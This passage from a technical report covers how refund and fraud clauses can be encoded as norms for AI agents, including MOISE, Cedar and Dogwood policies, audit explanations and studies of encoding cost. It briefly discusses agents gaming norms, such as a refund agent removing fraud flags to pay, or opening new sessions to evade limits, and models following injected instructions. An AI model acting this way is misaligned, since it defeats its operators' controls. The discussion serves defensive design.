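A file of encoded clauses doesn't specify which program has to obey them. Clause r3 lets "the agent" refund a purchase, which is clear while the company has only one agent. If the company later uses separate agents to talk to customers, check for fraud and move the money, somebody has to decide which of them r3 and r4 apply to.

Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several programs cooperate or compete, usually attach norms to roles. An agent takes on the norms of its role, so the company can replace a program without rewriting the clauses. *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) defines normative multi-agent systems as those in which agents can decide whether to follow the norms. A company may not want to give that choice to an agent with access to its money, and the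 systems below differ in how much choice they allow.

### MOISE

Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2002), in *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations*, extended an earlier model called MOISE. They describe an organization in three parts, using a soccer team as the example:

- The structure lists the roles, the groups they belong to and the links between them. The coach has authority over the players, and a team needs one leader and one or two coaches. An agent can combine two roles only if the designer has declared them compatible.
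- The tasks form a tree of goals. To score, the team moves the ball to midfield, then to the attack field, and then kicks it at the opponents' goal. The designer groups these goals into missions, which agents commit to.
- The duties link roles to missions. The goalkeeper may start an attack, and the other players must then take on their missions.

Only the duties mention both roles and missions, so a designer can change the team's plays without redefining its roles.

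*Moise specifications* (Hübner, 2013) defines a norm as ⟨id, c, ρ, d, m, ttf⟩. Under such a norm, when condition c holds, agents in role ρ must or may (depending on d) commit to mission m before the deadline ttf. The model has no operator for prohibition. Instead, the platform lets an agent take on a mission only if some norm obliges or permits its role to do so. The encoder therefore has to express r4 in another way.

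### The refund task in MOISE

Suppose the company creates the roles refund_agent and fraud_checker and doesn't declare them compatible, so no agent can play both. A refund consists of two goals in sequence, "clear" (confirm that the account isn't flagged) and then "pay". Each goal has its own mission:

| Clause | Condition | Role | Type | Mission | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r3 | purchase | refund_agent | Permitted | mPay | None |
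| r4 | purchase, account not flagged | fraud_checker | Obliged | mClear | 1 day |

The checker must clear an ordinary account, and "pay" then becomes available to the refund agent. The checker has no duty to clear a flagged account. If it leaves the flagged account uncleared and the refund agent reports a payment anyway, the platform rejects the report. Rejecting the report protects the company's money only if the payment software takes its instructions from the platform.

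The encoding enforces r4 through the order of two tasks, but it no longer explicitly states the prohibition or the priority r4 > r3. An auditor looking for the rule that stopped a refund would find only that nobody had cleared the account.

In the version Hübner specifies, adding "account not flagged" to the condition of r3 could not replace the checker. When the platform translates the organization into executable rules, it keeps the conditions of obligations but drops those of permissions. It would record only that refund agents may take on mPay, and they could then pay refunds on any account.

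The translation also changes what "may" means. An agent that commits to a mission must achieve its goals, and by default it can't leave until it does. A refund agent that committed to mPay for a flagged account couldn't drop it, so it should wait for the checker to clear the account first. The encoder must therefore set the minimum number of agents for mPay to zero. Otherwise the checker's duty to clear the account wouldn't begin until an agent had committed to paying.

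### OperA and electronic institutions

OperA, a framework developed by Virginia Dignum, relies more on agreements. *An Organization-oriented Model for Agent Societies* (Dignum, Meyer and colleagues, 2002) sets out an early form of its three models. The organizational model defines the roles, the norms and the scenes in which roles interact. The social model assigns agents to the roles through contracts that state the conditions on which each agent takes part. The interaction model records what agents agree with each other within a scene.

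Because each agent has its own contract, two agents in the same role can work under different terms. The company could let an established refund agent pay up to $500 and a newly installed one up to $50, without creating a second role.

Electronic institutions control their agents more tightly. An agent can act only by sending messages, and each message goes through a governor, a program that passes it on only if the institution's protocol allows it at that point. The protocol divides the work into scenes. *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems* (Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman, 2008) mentions an auction with separate scenes for registration, the auction itself and the settlement of bills. For refunds, the fraud check and the payment could be separate scenes, and the governor would hold back a payment message from any agent that hadn't passed the check.

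### Preventing a breach or responding to it

A governor makes some breaches impossible. In *Organisational Programming*, Hübner (2009) calls this regimentation and distinguishes it from enforcement, which responds to a breach after it happens. Hübner, Sichman and Boissier built S-Moise+, a platform that ensures the agents running on it follow the organization's constraints.

In the 2013 version of MOISE, regimentation is the default. The designer can switch to enforcement by adding a norm whose condition is the breach. For the refund task, this norm could give a supervisor three hours to take on a sanctioning mission after any payment on an uncleared account. In Hübner's example, a team is writing a paper, and if a writer doesn't commit to the work within a day, the editor has three hours to take on the mission of sanctioning the writer.

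Prevention suits r2 and r4, because the agent can't restore a deleted record and the company may never recover money from a fraudster. It doesn't work for r1, because blocking an agent's actions never makes it delete anything. Prevention also leaves no way to override a mistaken fact. If the fraud team flags the wrong account, a platform that prevents breaches will block an honest customer's refund. Under enforcement, an employee could pay it and explain afterwards.

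A penalty can deter a software agent if the agent takes penalties into account when deciding what to do. Santos and colleagues describe two designs in which agents weigh rewards and punishments. An agent facing two conflicting norms adds up the value of obeying the first and breaking the second, does the same for the reverse, and chooses the option with the higher total. An agent built on a language model usually doesn't calculate a total that a penalty could change, so the company would do better to reverse the payment, suspend the agent's access or alert a person.

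Penalties can also teach an agent to game the norms. Alcaraz, who trains agents through rewards, describes this problem as norm avoidance. An agent may, for example, bring about circumstances in which a norm no longer applies. A refund agent that could edit fraud flags might learn to remove the flag and then pay, without breaching r4. Making the roles of refund agent and fraud checker incompatible removes that opportunity.

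### Narrowing one norm to make room for another

Neither prevention nor enforcement helps an agent whose norms conflict. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat a prohibition as conflicting with an obligation or permission if three things hold:

1. Some choice of values for the variables makes the agents, roles and actions in the two norms identical. Finding such a choice is called unification.
2. Some values satisfy the limits in both norms.
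3. The periods when the norms are in force overlap.

Their example concerns placing a sensor, s1, at position (X, Y) on a grid:

O deploy(s1, X, Y), where 10 ≤ X ≤ 50 and 5 ≤ Y ≤ 45
F deploy(s1, X, Y), where 5 ≤ X ≤ 60 and 15 ≤ Y ≤ 40

The actions unify, and both sets of limits hold where 10 ≤ X ≤ 50 and 15 ≤ Y ≤ 40. (The paper prints the upper limit for X as 60, which is a slip.) The program resolves the conflict by narrowing one of the norms. To narrow the prohibition, it makes one copy for each of the obligation's four limits and adds the opposite of that limit:

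| Added to the prohibition | What the copy forbids |
|---|---|
| X < 10 | Positions with 5 ≤ X < 10 and 15 ≤ Y ≤ 40 |
| X > 50 | Positions with 50 < X ≤ 60 and 15 ≤ Y ≤ 40 |
| Y < 5 | Nothing, since Y must be at least 15 |
| Y > 45 | Nothing, since Y must be at most 40 |

The first two copies replace the original prohibition, so the agent can now place the sensor anywhere the obligation covers.

The basic method doesn't handle norms with conditions, so the refund clauses need the flag as part of the action, as in refund(Purchase, Flag). If r3 is narrowed to remove the conflict, it still permits every refund where Flag isn't "yes". If r4 is narrowed instead, it no longer applies to any refund, because r3 covers refunds with any value of Flag. Ranking r3 above r4 by source has the same result as narrowing r4.

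The designer can write policies that determine which norm gives way, such as "narrow the older one". If no policy applies, the program narrows the new norm. Without policies, the clause entered first therefore prevails, which is the reverse of the legal rule that a later law overrides an earlier one.

The number of copies can also grow exponentially. If a new norm conflicts with n existing ones, each with c limits, narrowing the new norm can produce cⁿ copies, which is over a million for ten norms with four limits each. Vasconcelos and colleagues think such growth is unlikely in practice and suggest setting an upper bound. Narrowing the existing norms instead produces at most n × c copies.

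For a company, a bigger drawback is probably that a narrowed clause is harder to trace, because it no longer matches the sentence its owners wrote. The same happens when an encoder folds exceptions into r3. Removing a norm is also laborious, because the program has to undo every narrowing the norm caused. To do this, it keeps a complete history, returns to the state before the norm was added, and adds all the later norms again. If the company had used a priority instead, it could just delete the norm and the priority.

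### What the survey found

Most of the methods that Santos and colleagues reviewed resolve conflicts by giving one norm priority, while fewer do so by rewriting norms. Some methods run before the agents start work and others run during it. All can find direct conflicts, in which two norms concern the same behaviour, but only some can find indirect conflicts, whose detection requires knowledge of how different actions are related.

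A rescue operation described by Vasconcelos and colleagues shows why indirect conflicts are easy to miss. A commander must evacuate stranded workers and may not share intelligence gathered by drones, and helicopters may not fly in bad weather. These norms seem compatible until the weather deteriorates at sea. The commander then needs another team's land-based helicopters, and that team needs the intelligence that the commander may not share.

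Methods differ in how they decide which norm takes priority. One ranks roles, so a Christian soldier ordered to kill an enemy follows the soldier's norm if "soldier" ranks above "Christian". The OWL-POLAR system restricts the traditional rules that later norms override earlier ones and specific norms override general ones. The first rule applies only if the same authority issued both norms, and the second only if both norms belong to the same organization. These restrictions seem sensible for a company, where a team shouldn't gain priority over other teams by reissuing its procedure every month.

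Most of the methods that Santos and colleagues could analyse run in linear or polynomial time, so computation time is rarely an obstacle. Some publications gave no algorithm to analyse. Combining methods is harder, because several represent norms in ways that no other method can use. A company that wanted to find conflicts with one method and resolve them with another might have to re-encode its clauses.

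### Planning while norms change

Olson and colleagues' 2026 dialogue agent keeps each norm as a user stated it. Before each act, it checks whether the act is currently permissible, and if it isn't, the agent doesn't carry out its plan. A new norm takes effect at the next check, and the agent has no rewritten norms to restore.

The order of the norms can matter. Suppose a user, Karli, says that the agent must share her health conditions with her children, and later says, "Do not share my medical records." The ban covers the earlier instruction, so the agent must not tell the children. In the reverse order, the instruction about the children would be an exception to the ban. If the two norms only partly overlap, the prohibition prevails in either order. This approach is cautious about privacy but could surprise a company. If a company allowed its agents to give addresses to couriers and later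 issued a general ban on sharing customer data, the agents could no longer give couriers the addresses they need for deliveries.

Olson and colleagues tested the agent on 1,536 synthetic dialogues, each with two preference statements, two norms and a question. In one, Plato forbids the agent from sharing his drink preferences with Socrates, then permits it to share his juice preferences. Socrates asks what Plato likes, and the agent should decline to answer. The agent responded correctly in every dialogue. This is good evidence that the program implements the calculus, but each dialogue had only two norms, so the test couldn't reveal a conflict that involves three. The test also covered only one kind of act, sharing preferences.

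In this system, an obligation makes an act permissible but never prompts the agent to do it. Under r1, the agent would be permitted to delete a record after a request but would have no reason to do so.

### AgentCore Policy

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a simpler kind of control for AI agents as part of AgentCore, its service for running them. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) dates the general release of the policy component to 3 March. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each tool call against the company's rules, much as a governor checks messages. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the check sits outside the agent because a language model can make mistakes or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in its input. A company therefore shouldn't trust the model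 to enforce its own limits. The gateway also hides from the model any tool that the rules would always deny.

Administrators write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language, or describe them in English for a language model to translate. Each Cedar rule permits or forbids an action under stated conditions. The gateway allows a call only if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it. The refund clauses need no separate priority:

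```
permit (principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource);
forbid (principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { principal.hasTag("flagged") &&
       principal.getTag("flagged") == "yes" };
```

The code above reads the flag from the user's login token. AWS distinguishes the token's data, which the model can't alter, from the arguments that the model supplies in the tool call. If the flag were one of those arguments, the model could get it wrong and the gateway would pay the refund. However, if the token contains no flag status, the ban doesn't apply and the refund goes through. It would be safer to permit refunds only when the token marks the account as not flagged.

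### Gold customers' refunds

AWS illustrates a conflict with two rules, which in simplified form are:

permit ProcessRefund when the customer is gold and the amount is under $100
forbid ProcessRefund when the customer is gold or platinum and the amount is under $500

The specificity test from the section on computing priorities would favour the permission. A gold customer is a gold or platinum customer, and an amount under $100 is under $500, so the permission's conditions imply the prohibition's. The reverse isn't true. The two approaches give these results for gold customers:

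| Refund | Rules that apply | Cedar | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | Both | Denied | Permitted |
| $300 | Prohibition | Denied | Forbidden |
| $600 | Neither | Denied | No rule applies |

Under Cedar, the permission has no effect and gold customers get no refunds. Whoever wrote the permission presumably meant it as an exception, so specificity gives the more plausible reading here.

When an administrator attaches the rules to a gateway, AgentCore analyses them together. If it finds a conflict of this kind, it rejects them and describes the problem. The administrator could then limit the ban on gold customers to refunds of $100 or more. This writes the exception into the general rule, with the usual loss of traceability, but a person resolves the conflict before the agent handles any money.

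### What the fixed rule gains and loses

A prohibition always prevails, so nobody can change a decision by reordering the rules or re-entering an old clause. This was possible in the system of Vasconcelos and colleagues when no policy applied.

The fixed rule and Cedar's lack of loops also make automated analysis possible. Analysis software turns the rules into mathematical formulas and can prove facts about every possible request. In one of AWS's examples, a rule requires a customer to be both gold and platinum, so it never permits anything. In another, a rule permits a discount if the quantity is at least 100 or less than 100, so it always permits the discount.

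The analysis can also compare two versions of a rulebook. In AWS's example, a company gives bulk discounts on orders of 50 items or more, except on limited-edition products. It then narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. The software reports that the new version is more permissive, even though adding a condition looks like tightening the rule. This would be useful to a company amending r3, because stored test cases can miss an accidental change.

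The main drawback is that a permission can never override a prohibition, so the encoder would have to write any exception to r4 into r4 itself, as with the similar setting in ODRL. Rank has no effect either. The fraud team could block every refund in the company with one rule, even refunds that the Group Refund Policy permits, though it couldn't permit anything that a group policy forbids. This bias towards refusal seems reasonable for an agent that pays out money, since a wrongly refused customer can complain and a person can correct the mistake.

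Cedar also can't express a duty to act. It can enforce r2 by stopping the agent from deleting a record under legal hold, but it can only permit the deletion that r1 requires.

### Rules about earlier actions

Cedar considers each request by itself, so it can't require an approval before a refund or limit the total that an agent pays out. In late July 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to what the agent has already done. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of an agent that may sell shares only if somebody approved the sale within the past hour. Adapted to refunds, the rule would be:

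```
permit (principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h Action::"ApproveRefund"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.purchase: context.input.purchase,
    output.approved: true }
};
```

The third line from the end ensures that the approval was for this purchase. Other operators count earlier actions or add up amounts. A prohibition still prevails over a permission, so this rule wouldn't let a manager approve a refund that r4 forbids.

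These rules are easy to get subtly wrong, because a one-word difference can change what they allow. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* describes a $5,000 cap on transfers and an agent that sends three requests for $2,000 at the same moment. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third.

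Automated analysis would be especially valuable for such rules, but it doesn't work on conditions about the past. According to InfoQ, AWS made Dogwood a separate language so that companies using only Cedar keep the analysis. A company that adds Dogwood rules has to go back to checking them with test cases. It can also run the rules in a mode that logs their results without blocking anything.

A rule can consider only events from the current session, going back at most 24 hours, so it can't count the 30 days in r1. The caller supplies the session's identifier, and a new session starts with an empty history, so a limit of three refunds per session doesn't stop an agent from issuing more by opening new sessions. Adding or changing a temporal rule ends open sessions, and approvals recorded in them no longer count.

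AWS plans to add support for rules about what must eventually happen, which r1 and r5 would need. Until then, the company needs another program to track deadlines and alert the agent when a deletion or a notice is due.

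## Explaining a decision for an audit

When a gateway stops a refund that r4 forbids, a customer who complains, or an auditor who reviews the complaint, will want to know why r4 prevailed over r3. A derivation in defeasible logic provides most of the answer, because each line cites the facts, rules and priorities it depends on. To complete the explanation, the company mainly has to add where each of these came from.

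### The record of a refused refund

Suppose a customer buys a kettle on 4 May and asks for a refund on 9 May. The fraud team has had a case open on the account since 28 April. The company has adopted r4 > r3, relying on the clause in the Group Refund Policy that lets procedures restrict refunds to prevent fraud. It has also added a clause, "recall", which permits refunds of recalled goods even on flagged accounts:

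definition: case_open → flagged_account
r3: purchase ⇒P refund
r4: purchase, flagged_account ⇒O ¬refund
recall: recalled ⇒P refund
r4 > r3, recall > r4

The program derives:

1. +∂ purchase (fact)
2. +∂ case_open (fact)
3. +∂ flagged_account (from 2, by the definition)
4. −∂ recalled (the kettle is not on the recall list)
5. +∂O ¬refund (r4 applies by 1 and 3 and beats r3; "recall" fails by 4)
6. −∂P refund (r4 applies, and no applicable rule beats it)

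With the sources added, the full record could look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Refund of a kettle, received 9 May at 10:02 |
| Facts and sources | purchase: order database, 4 May; case_open: fraud register, since 28 April; ¬recalled: recall list; agent read all three at 10:02 |
| Applicable clauses | r3 (Group Refund Policy); r4 and the definition of a flagged account (Fraud Procedure) |
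| Clause that did not apply | recall |
| Conflict | r3 permits the refund and r4 forbids it |
| Priority | r4 > r3 |
| Ground | Restriction clause in the Group Refund Policy; owners' approval of 12 January |
| Conclusion | Refund forbidden (+∂O ¬refund) and not permitted (−∂P refund) |
| Versions | Rulebook of 1 May; reasoner with ambiguity blocking and team defeat |
| Action | No payment; reply sent at 10:03 |

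The program can fill in the ground for a priority only if the encoder stored it with the priority. The auditor should get the whole table, but the customer needs only a sentence or two. The company may not want to tell a suspected fraudster about an open case, so the customer's version might just cite the policy and explain how to appeal.

### Follow-up questions

A record is only the first step in holding an agent to account. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) review research from several fields and describe three phases of accountability. The agent first gives information about its conduct. Those holding it to account then question it, and the agent defends what it did. Finally, they reach a judgment, which may lead to a sanction or a remedy. Cranefield and Oren offer this as a research agenda for software agents and note that an agent must decide in advance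 which information to keep.

Dialogue-style explanations serve the second phase. Formal argumentation suits them because an objection to a decision is an attack on one of its arguments. If the auditor objects that r3 permits refunds, the program cites r4 and the priority. If the auditor asks what justifies the priority, the program cites the restriction clause. Each answer covers only the part in question, so the auditor doesn't have to read the whole derivation. If the auditor asks whether the fraud team had good reason to open the case, a person has to answer, because the encoding contains nothing relevant to that question.

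The customer's question is more likely to be "Why not a refund?" A contrastive explanation answers it by identifying what would have had to be different. The program can find this out by changing one thing at a time and running the case again:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| No open fraud case | Refund permitted by r3 |
| Kettle on the recall list | Refund permitted by "recall" |
| No priority between r3 and r4 | Refund neither forbidden nor expressly permitted |
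| r3 > r4 instead | Refund permitted by r3 |

The first two rows are useful to the customer, who may be able to show that the fraud team flagged the wrong account. The other two are for the policy owners.

Changing one fact at a time can miss what would change the decision. If the fraud team has two cases open on an account, closing only one leaves the account flagged, so the program also has to try changing facts in pairs.

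### Explanations that survive new facts

An auditor may also ask whether the refusal would still stand if someone looked further. *Stable Normative Explanations* gives a precise version of this question. A set of facts F is a stable explanation of a conclusion, given rules R and priorities >, if:

1. (F, R, >) yields the conclusion;
2. (F′, R, >) also yields it for every consistent set F′ that adds further facts to F.

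Only statements that no rule can establish count as facts here, so the explanation has to cite the open case instead of the flag.

For the kettle, the set {purchase, case_open} meets the first condition but not the second, because adding "recalled" would lift the prohibition. The set {purchase, case_open, ¬recalled} meets both. An agent that never looked at the recall list would also refuse the refund, since the program treats a missing fact as false. But its explanation would be unstable, so the auditor could see that the agent skipped a check that could have changed the outcome.

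The paper's example uses the Australian ban on unlicensed credit business. Someone may engage in credit activities because they act for a licensed company, but this explanation is unstable because an unpaid debt would make the person count as insolvent, and the resulting ban would remove the permission. The paper lists holding a licence oneself as a stable explanation, but under its printed priorities the same debt defeats that permission too. This mistake is easy to make by hand, which is a good reason to check explanations with a program.

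Checking whether an explanation is stable can be slow. The paper proves that the problem is co-NP-complete, even though deriving a conclusion takes only polynomial time. With twenty unknown facts, a program that tries every combination of true and false has about a million cases to run. A refund depends on far fewer unknown facts, so the check would probably be fast enough for the company to use there.

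Additional facts cannot overturn a stable decision, but a correction to an existing fact or a new clause can. For example, if the fraud team admits that it entered the case under the wrong customer number, case_open is false and the refusal loses its basis.

### What the record proves

Anyone with the rules, the facts and the reasoner can run the case again and confirm that the refusal follows from the encoding. This proves less than it may seem to:

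- **The encoding may be wrong.** Competent encoders can disagree about what a clause means, and the program will apply either version equally well.
- **The facts may be wrong.** The record shows that the agent read the fraud register at 10:02, but the register itself may contain an error. If a language model extracted a fact from an e-mail, it may have misread it.
- **The agent may not have acted on the conclusion.** It could have paid the refund anyway, or decided first and run the program afterwards to obtain a justification.

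The company can narrow the last gap by making the payment software accept only refunds that the reasoner has approved. The auditor should also start from the payments and look for matching records, because starting from the records would miss any refund without one.

A decision can also be wrong even when its record is complete. *Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) compared 13 ways of having a language model answer 600 questions about synthetic policies. One of them filled in every field needed to reconstruct its decisions, but only 53.8% of those decisions matched the reference answers. Adding a controller with fixed rules raised this to 61.2%. The controller corrected 181 wrong decisions but made 137 correct ones wrong.

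### The model's own explanation

It would be much easier to ask the model why it refused the refund, but its answer may have little to do with how it reached the decision, and may also become harder to check. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

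Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *LIVEMACE*, measured how far models' compliance with rules can diverge from the quality of their explanations. Five models traded with simulated money on live markets for about 30 days under rules ranked in three levels. They had to state which rules they had checked and how they had resolved any conflicts. A program scored their compliance from 0 to 1, and a language model scored their explanations. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.847 for compliance but only 0.623 for its explanations. Many of its compliant decisions included little explicit checking of the rules, and some relied on wrong figures for its holdings. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored well on both, with 0.872 and 0.882. An auditor who has only the explanation can't tell whether it came from a model like DeepSeek-V3.2 or one like Gemini 3.1 Pro.

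A derivation doesn't have this problem, because the program computes the conclusion from the rules the derivation cites. But if a language model supplies the facts, the auditor still has to trust that the model got them right.

### PolicyGuard

*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) tested this division of labour on a real company's policies. The system reviews non-disclosure agreements, contracts in which one party promises to keep the other's information secret. A language model turns each company guideline into a logical formula and writes a true-or-false question for each atom. To review a contract, a model answers the questions and quotes its evidence, and a solver then applies the formula.

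One rule flags definitions of "confidential information" that are too broad. It uses five questions:

- w: does the definition cover written information?
- m: must written information carry a confidentiality mark?
- o: does the definition cover spoken information?
- c: must someone confirm spoken information in writing?
- x: does the contract waive marking altogether?

The formula is (w ∧ ¬m) ∨ (o ∧ ¬c) ∨ x. A reviewer who disagrees with a flag can see which answer caused it.

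The test covered 95 guidelines and five contracts, giving 475 decisions that the company's legal team had verified. PolicyGuard, running on GPT-4.1, reached an F1 score of 73.7 for detecting non-compliance. F1 falls when a system misses breaches or raises false alarms. Four ways of prompting the same model with the guideline and the contract scored between 42.2 and 42.9, mainly because they raised too many false alarms. Accuracy is less informative because a system that never flagged anything would have been right 86.5% of the time.

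PolicyGuard was also more consistent, with 97.0% of its decisions identical across ten runs. An auditor who repeats a review will therefore usually get the same result, though the model's answers to the questions can vary.

Much of the gain seems to come from writing clearer rules. When Malik and colleagues gave the prompted model their tightened version of each rule alongside the original guideline, its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 84.4%. The full system reached 93.4%. A company could get nearly half of the improvement by rewriting its guidelines, without a solver.

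On a subset of 40 guidelines and four contracts, PolicyGuard with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.8. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which worked directly from the guidelines, scored 52.6 with the newer Sonnet 4.6 and 65.4 with Opus 4.6. Malik and colleagues conclude that PolicyGuard's advantage comes from its design rather than the model. That is plausible, but using Opus 4.6 instead of Sonnet 4.6 closed most of the gap, and both 4.6 models are now out of date.

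The other limits matter more for r1 to r5. All the guidelines came from one company, which did not allow their release. The system keeps no shared set of facts about a contract, so it could give inconsistent answers about the same party under two rules. Each rule is also a separate formula with no priority over any other, so an encoder would have to write r4 into r3's formula, which would hide the conflict between the two rules.

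In one case, the legal reviewers agreed that a rule had correctly flagged a clause but decided that this contract needed no action. They left the rule unchanged and treated the finding as an exception for that contract. A system with priorities could have encoded the exception and its reason.

### ArgRE and Springdrift

*ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records conflicts between five language-model agents as they negotiate the requirements for a piece of software. Each agent represents a different concern, such as safety or efficiency. The system treats every proposal, criticism and revision as an argument. A criticism attacks the proposal it concerns, and a revision attacks both the earlier version and the criticism it answers. For each accepted requirement, the system stores the agent that proposed it, the attacks on it, the counter-attacks that defended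 it and the semantics used.

In the paper's main example, the safety agent proposes allowing a self-driving car 500 milliseconds to combine its sensor data. The efficiency agent objects that the car has only 30 milliseconds. After two revisions, they agree on a fast path within 30 milliseconds, a slower background check and a fallback. But the final revision attacks only the version immediately before it. Every argument that attacked the original proposal has by then been defeated, so grounded semantics accepts the abandoned 500-millisecond limit along with the final design. The paper's diagram leaves the original proposal out of the accepted set, but the text includes it as a trace of the original intent that a later step merges into the final requirement.

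The calculation is correct, and the puzzling result comes from how the encoding represents a revision. A reader can work this out because the paper lists every attack. However, ArgRE produced a complete trace for only 40.9% of accepted requirements on average, and for 19.0% in the self-driving case.

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes software that keeps a language-model agent running for weeks and logs every model call, tool call and safety decision in files that it adds to but never rewrites. During a 23-day trial with one user, the logs grew to 24,035 entries. From these alone, Brady reconstructed a 56-second episode in which the agent made six model calls and five tool calls. Such logs would help an auditor compare what a reasoner concluded with what the agent did.

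When a planned action looks risky, Springdrift compares the norms behind the request with the agent's own. Each norm has a level, such as legal or professional, and a strength. Fixed rules decide which norm prevails, and Springdrift logs the rules it used. Brady tested all 7,056 possible pairs of norms. Every pair produced a result, and repeated runs produced the same results. Brady acknowledges that this tests the rules themselves, not whether they make the agent safer.

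Two of the worked examples show why a list of rules may not be enough for an auditor. In the first, someone asks the agent to send a client an unreviewed report. A legal norm outranks the request, so a rule about legal norms prohibits the action. In the second, someone asks for research on EU regulation. A legal norm again outranks the request, but the same rule permits the action on the ground that the agent's norms have been upheld. An auditor would need the exact definition of the rule in use, as well as its number.

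### Whether reviewers catch more errors

The best reason to keep such records would be that they help reviewers find more mistakes, but the evidence for this is thin. Cheng and colleagues asked three outside raters to score how well ArgRE justified 21 requirements, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.32, against 3.07 for a version without argumentation. But the raters saw only a list of final requirements for that version, so almost any explanation should have scored higher. The raters also agreed only weakly with each other. Cheng and colleagues leave the question of whether the traces help reviewers find defects or work faster to future work.

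PolicyGuard's case studies are more encouraging, though they are only anecdotes. Reviewers traced one error to a question that asked whether information had to be marked but wrongly added "at the time of disclosure". They traced another to a formula that combined correct answers in the wrong way. In each case they could fix one part without changing the rest, which would be hard with a single long prompt.

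Reviewers can read a rule and still miss a mistake in it, as most of the law students who certified the Catala code did. A company could run its own test by planting errors in past decisions, such as a reversed priority or a flag with the wrong date. It could then give some reviewers the full record and others the model's own explanation, and count how many errors each group finds.

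## Measuring the cost and accuracy of encoding

A complete record of a refused refund is of little use if the encoder encoded r4 incorrectly. A company deciding whether to formalize its policies therefore needs to know how long the work takes and how often the result is wrong. Most of the evidence on both comes from small experiments, and hardly any of it concerns priorities between rules.

### Pages per day

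Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* that an experienced person can encode 4 to 5 pages a day, and they mention serious concerns about burnout. They call the figure anecdotal, though it comes from many large projects. At that rate, one person would need 16 to 20 working days to encode an 81-page set of policies, and 200 to 250 working days, or about a year, for a 1,000-page set.

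In an experiment by Cristani and colleagues, 14 people encoded seven Italian legal texts at an average of four seconds per character, or two hours for a page of 1,800 characters. The fastest rate was 54 minutes a page, and the slowest was just under three hours, based on the paper's per-character figure. (The paper gives the slowest as 3 hours 57 minutes, which doesn't match that figure.) People who rated themselves as experts in the subject were only slightly faster.

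The two figures agree, but the experiment was small. The seven texts total less than six pages, so encoders had little chance to lose track of terms they had defined earlier. Cristani and colleagues had also chosen the 14 encoders from 30 recruits for their ability to encode correctly.

The two hours per page cover only the rules. Encoding the test scenarios took about as long per character as encoding the rules, although the researchers had expected it to take almost no time. They estimate that correcting small mistakes added about a fifth to the total. If a company wrote scenarios as long as its clauses, each page of clauses would take nearly five hours, and the 81-page set would take about 49 days instead of 20. The policy owners would also need time to answer questions, such as which date matters for the flag in r4.

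Encoding the clauses for a single agent is manageable. A few dozen clauses like r1 to r5 fit on two or three pages, so an encoder could write and test them within a week. The amount of work becomes a serious obstacle when a company wants to encode everything it has ever published.

### How often two encoders agree

An experiment on the Australian Copyright Act tested whether three legally trained coders would write the same rules. They first encoded some sections alone, then met to agree on a set of atoms before encoding other sections alone. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) compares the results with those of a follow-up, in which eight law students in Bangladesh worked in two groups of four. The students learned to build each atom from the parts of a sentence in a fixed order, so that "copyright subsists in the work" becomes Copyright_Subsist_Work.

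The table shows how much the encoders had in common, first as written and then after researchers had matched differently worded items by hand:

| | Atoms as written | Atoms matched by hand | Rules as written | Rules matched by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, working alone | 4.27% | 39.62% | 0% | 16.85% |
| First experiment, after agreeing on atoms | 57.64% | 84.86% | 1.01% | 38.72% |
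| Follow-up, working independently | 46.83% | 58.22% | 18.05% | 37.5% |
| Follow-up, with monitoring | 88.9% | 97.53% | 86.7% | 97.33% |

Some of the rise from 4.27% to 57.64% was automatic, because the coders had just written a shared list of atoms. The coders also encoded different sections in the two phases. The follow-up has the same weakness, since its students worked independently on much the same sections that the first coders had encoded before their joint session. If those sections are harder to encode consistently, both experiments exaggerate the benefit of help. Horner and colleagues quote different figures for the first experiment, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the pattern.

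The follow-up's most worrying result came from the students working independently. Although they had been trained and had encoded other sections under supervision, the two groups still shared fewer than one rule in five as written, and fewer than two in five after matching by hand. A company can't assume that encoders it has trained once will interpret new clauses the same way.

Two encodings of the same legal text can look completely different but lead to the same decisions. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from encoding an Australian law on financial products. One section of the law covers conduct that caused, or is likely to cause, people to suffer loss or damage. An encoder can write this as one long atom or as four short ones, for causing loss, causing damage, being likely to cause loss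 and being likely to cause damage. The team decided to split an atom only when keeping it whole would make the encoding legally inaccurate.

This may be why Cristani and colleagues could call encoding reliable while the copyright coders agreed on so little. Instead of comparing the text of the rules, they counted the scenarios that coders got wrong, which averaged about 6%. But the people who encoded the scenarios could look at the encoded law, which made it easier to choose matching atoms. Cristani and colleagues acknowledge that the error rate would otherwise have been higher.

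### What language models get right

A language model can draft rules in minutes. Horner and colleagues tested eight models on 22 extracts from the complaint-handling rules of the Australian telecommunications code. The prompt contained step-by-step instructions and three worked examples. They then compared the output with 52 rules written by experts, and counted a full match when both the conditions and the conclusion had the same meaning. Precision is the share of the model's rules that matched, and recall is the share of the experts' rules that the model found. The main results were:

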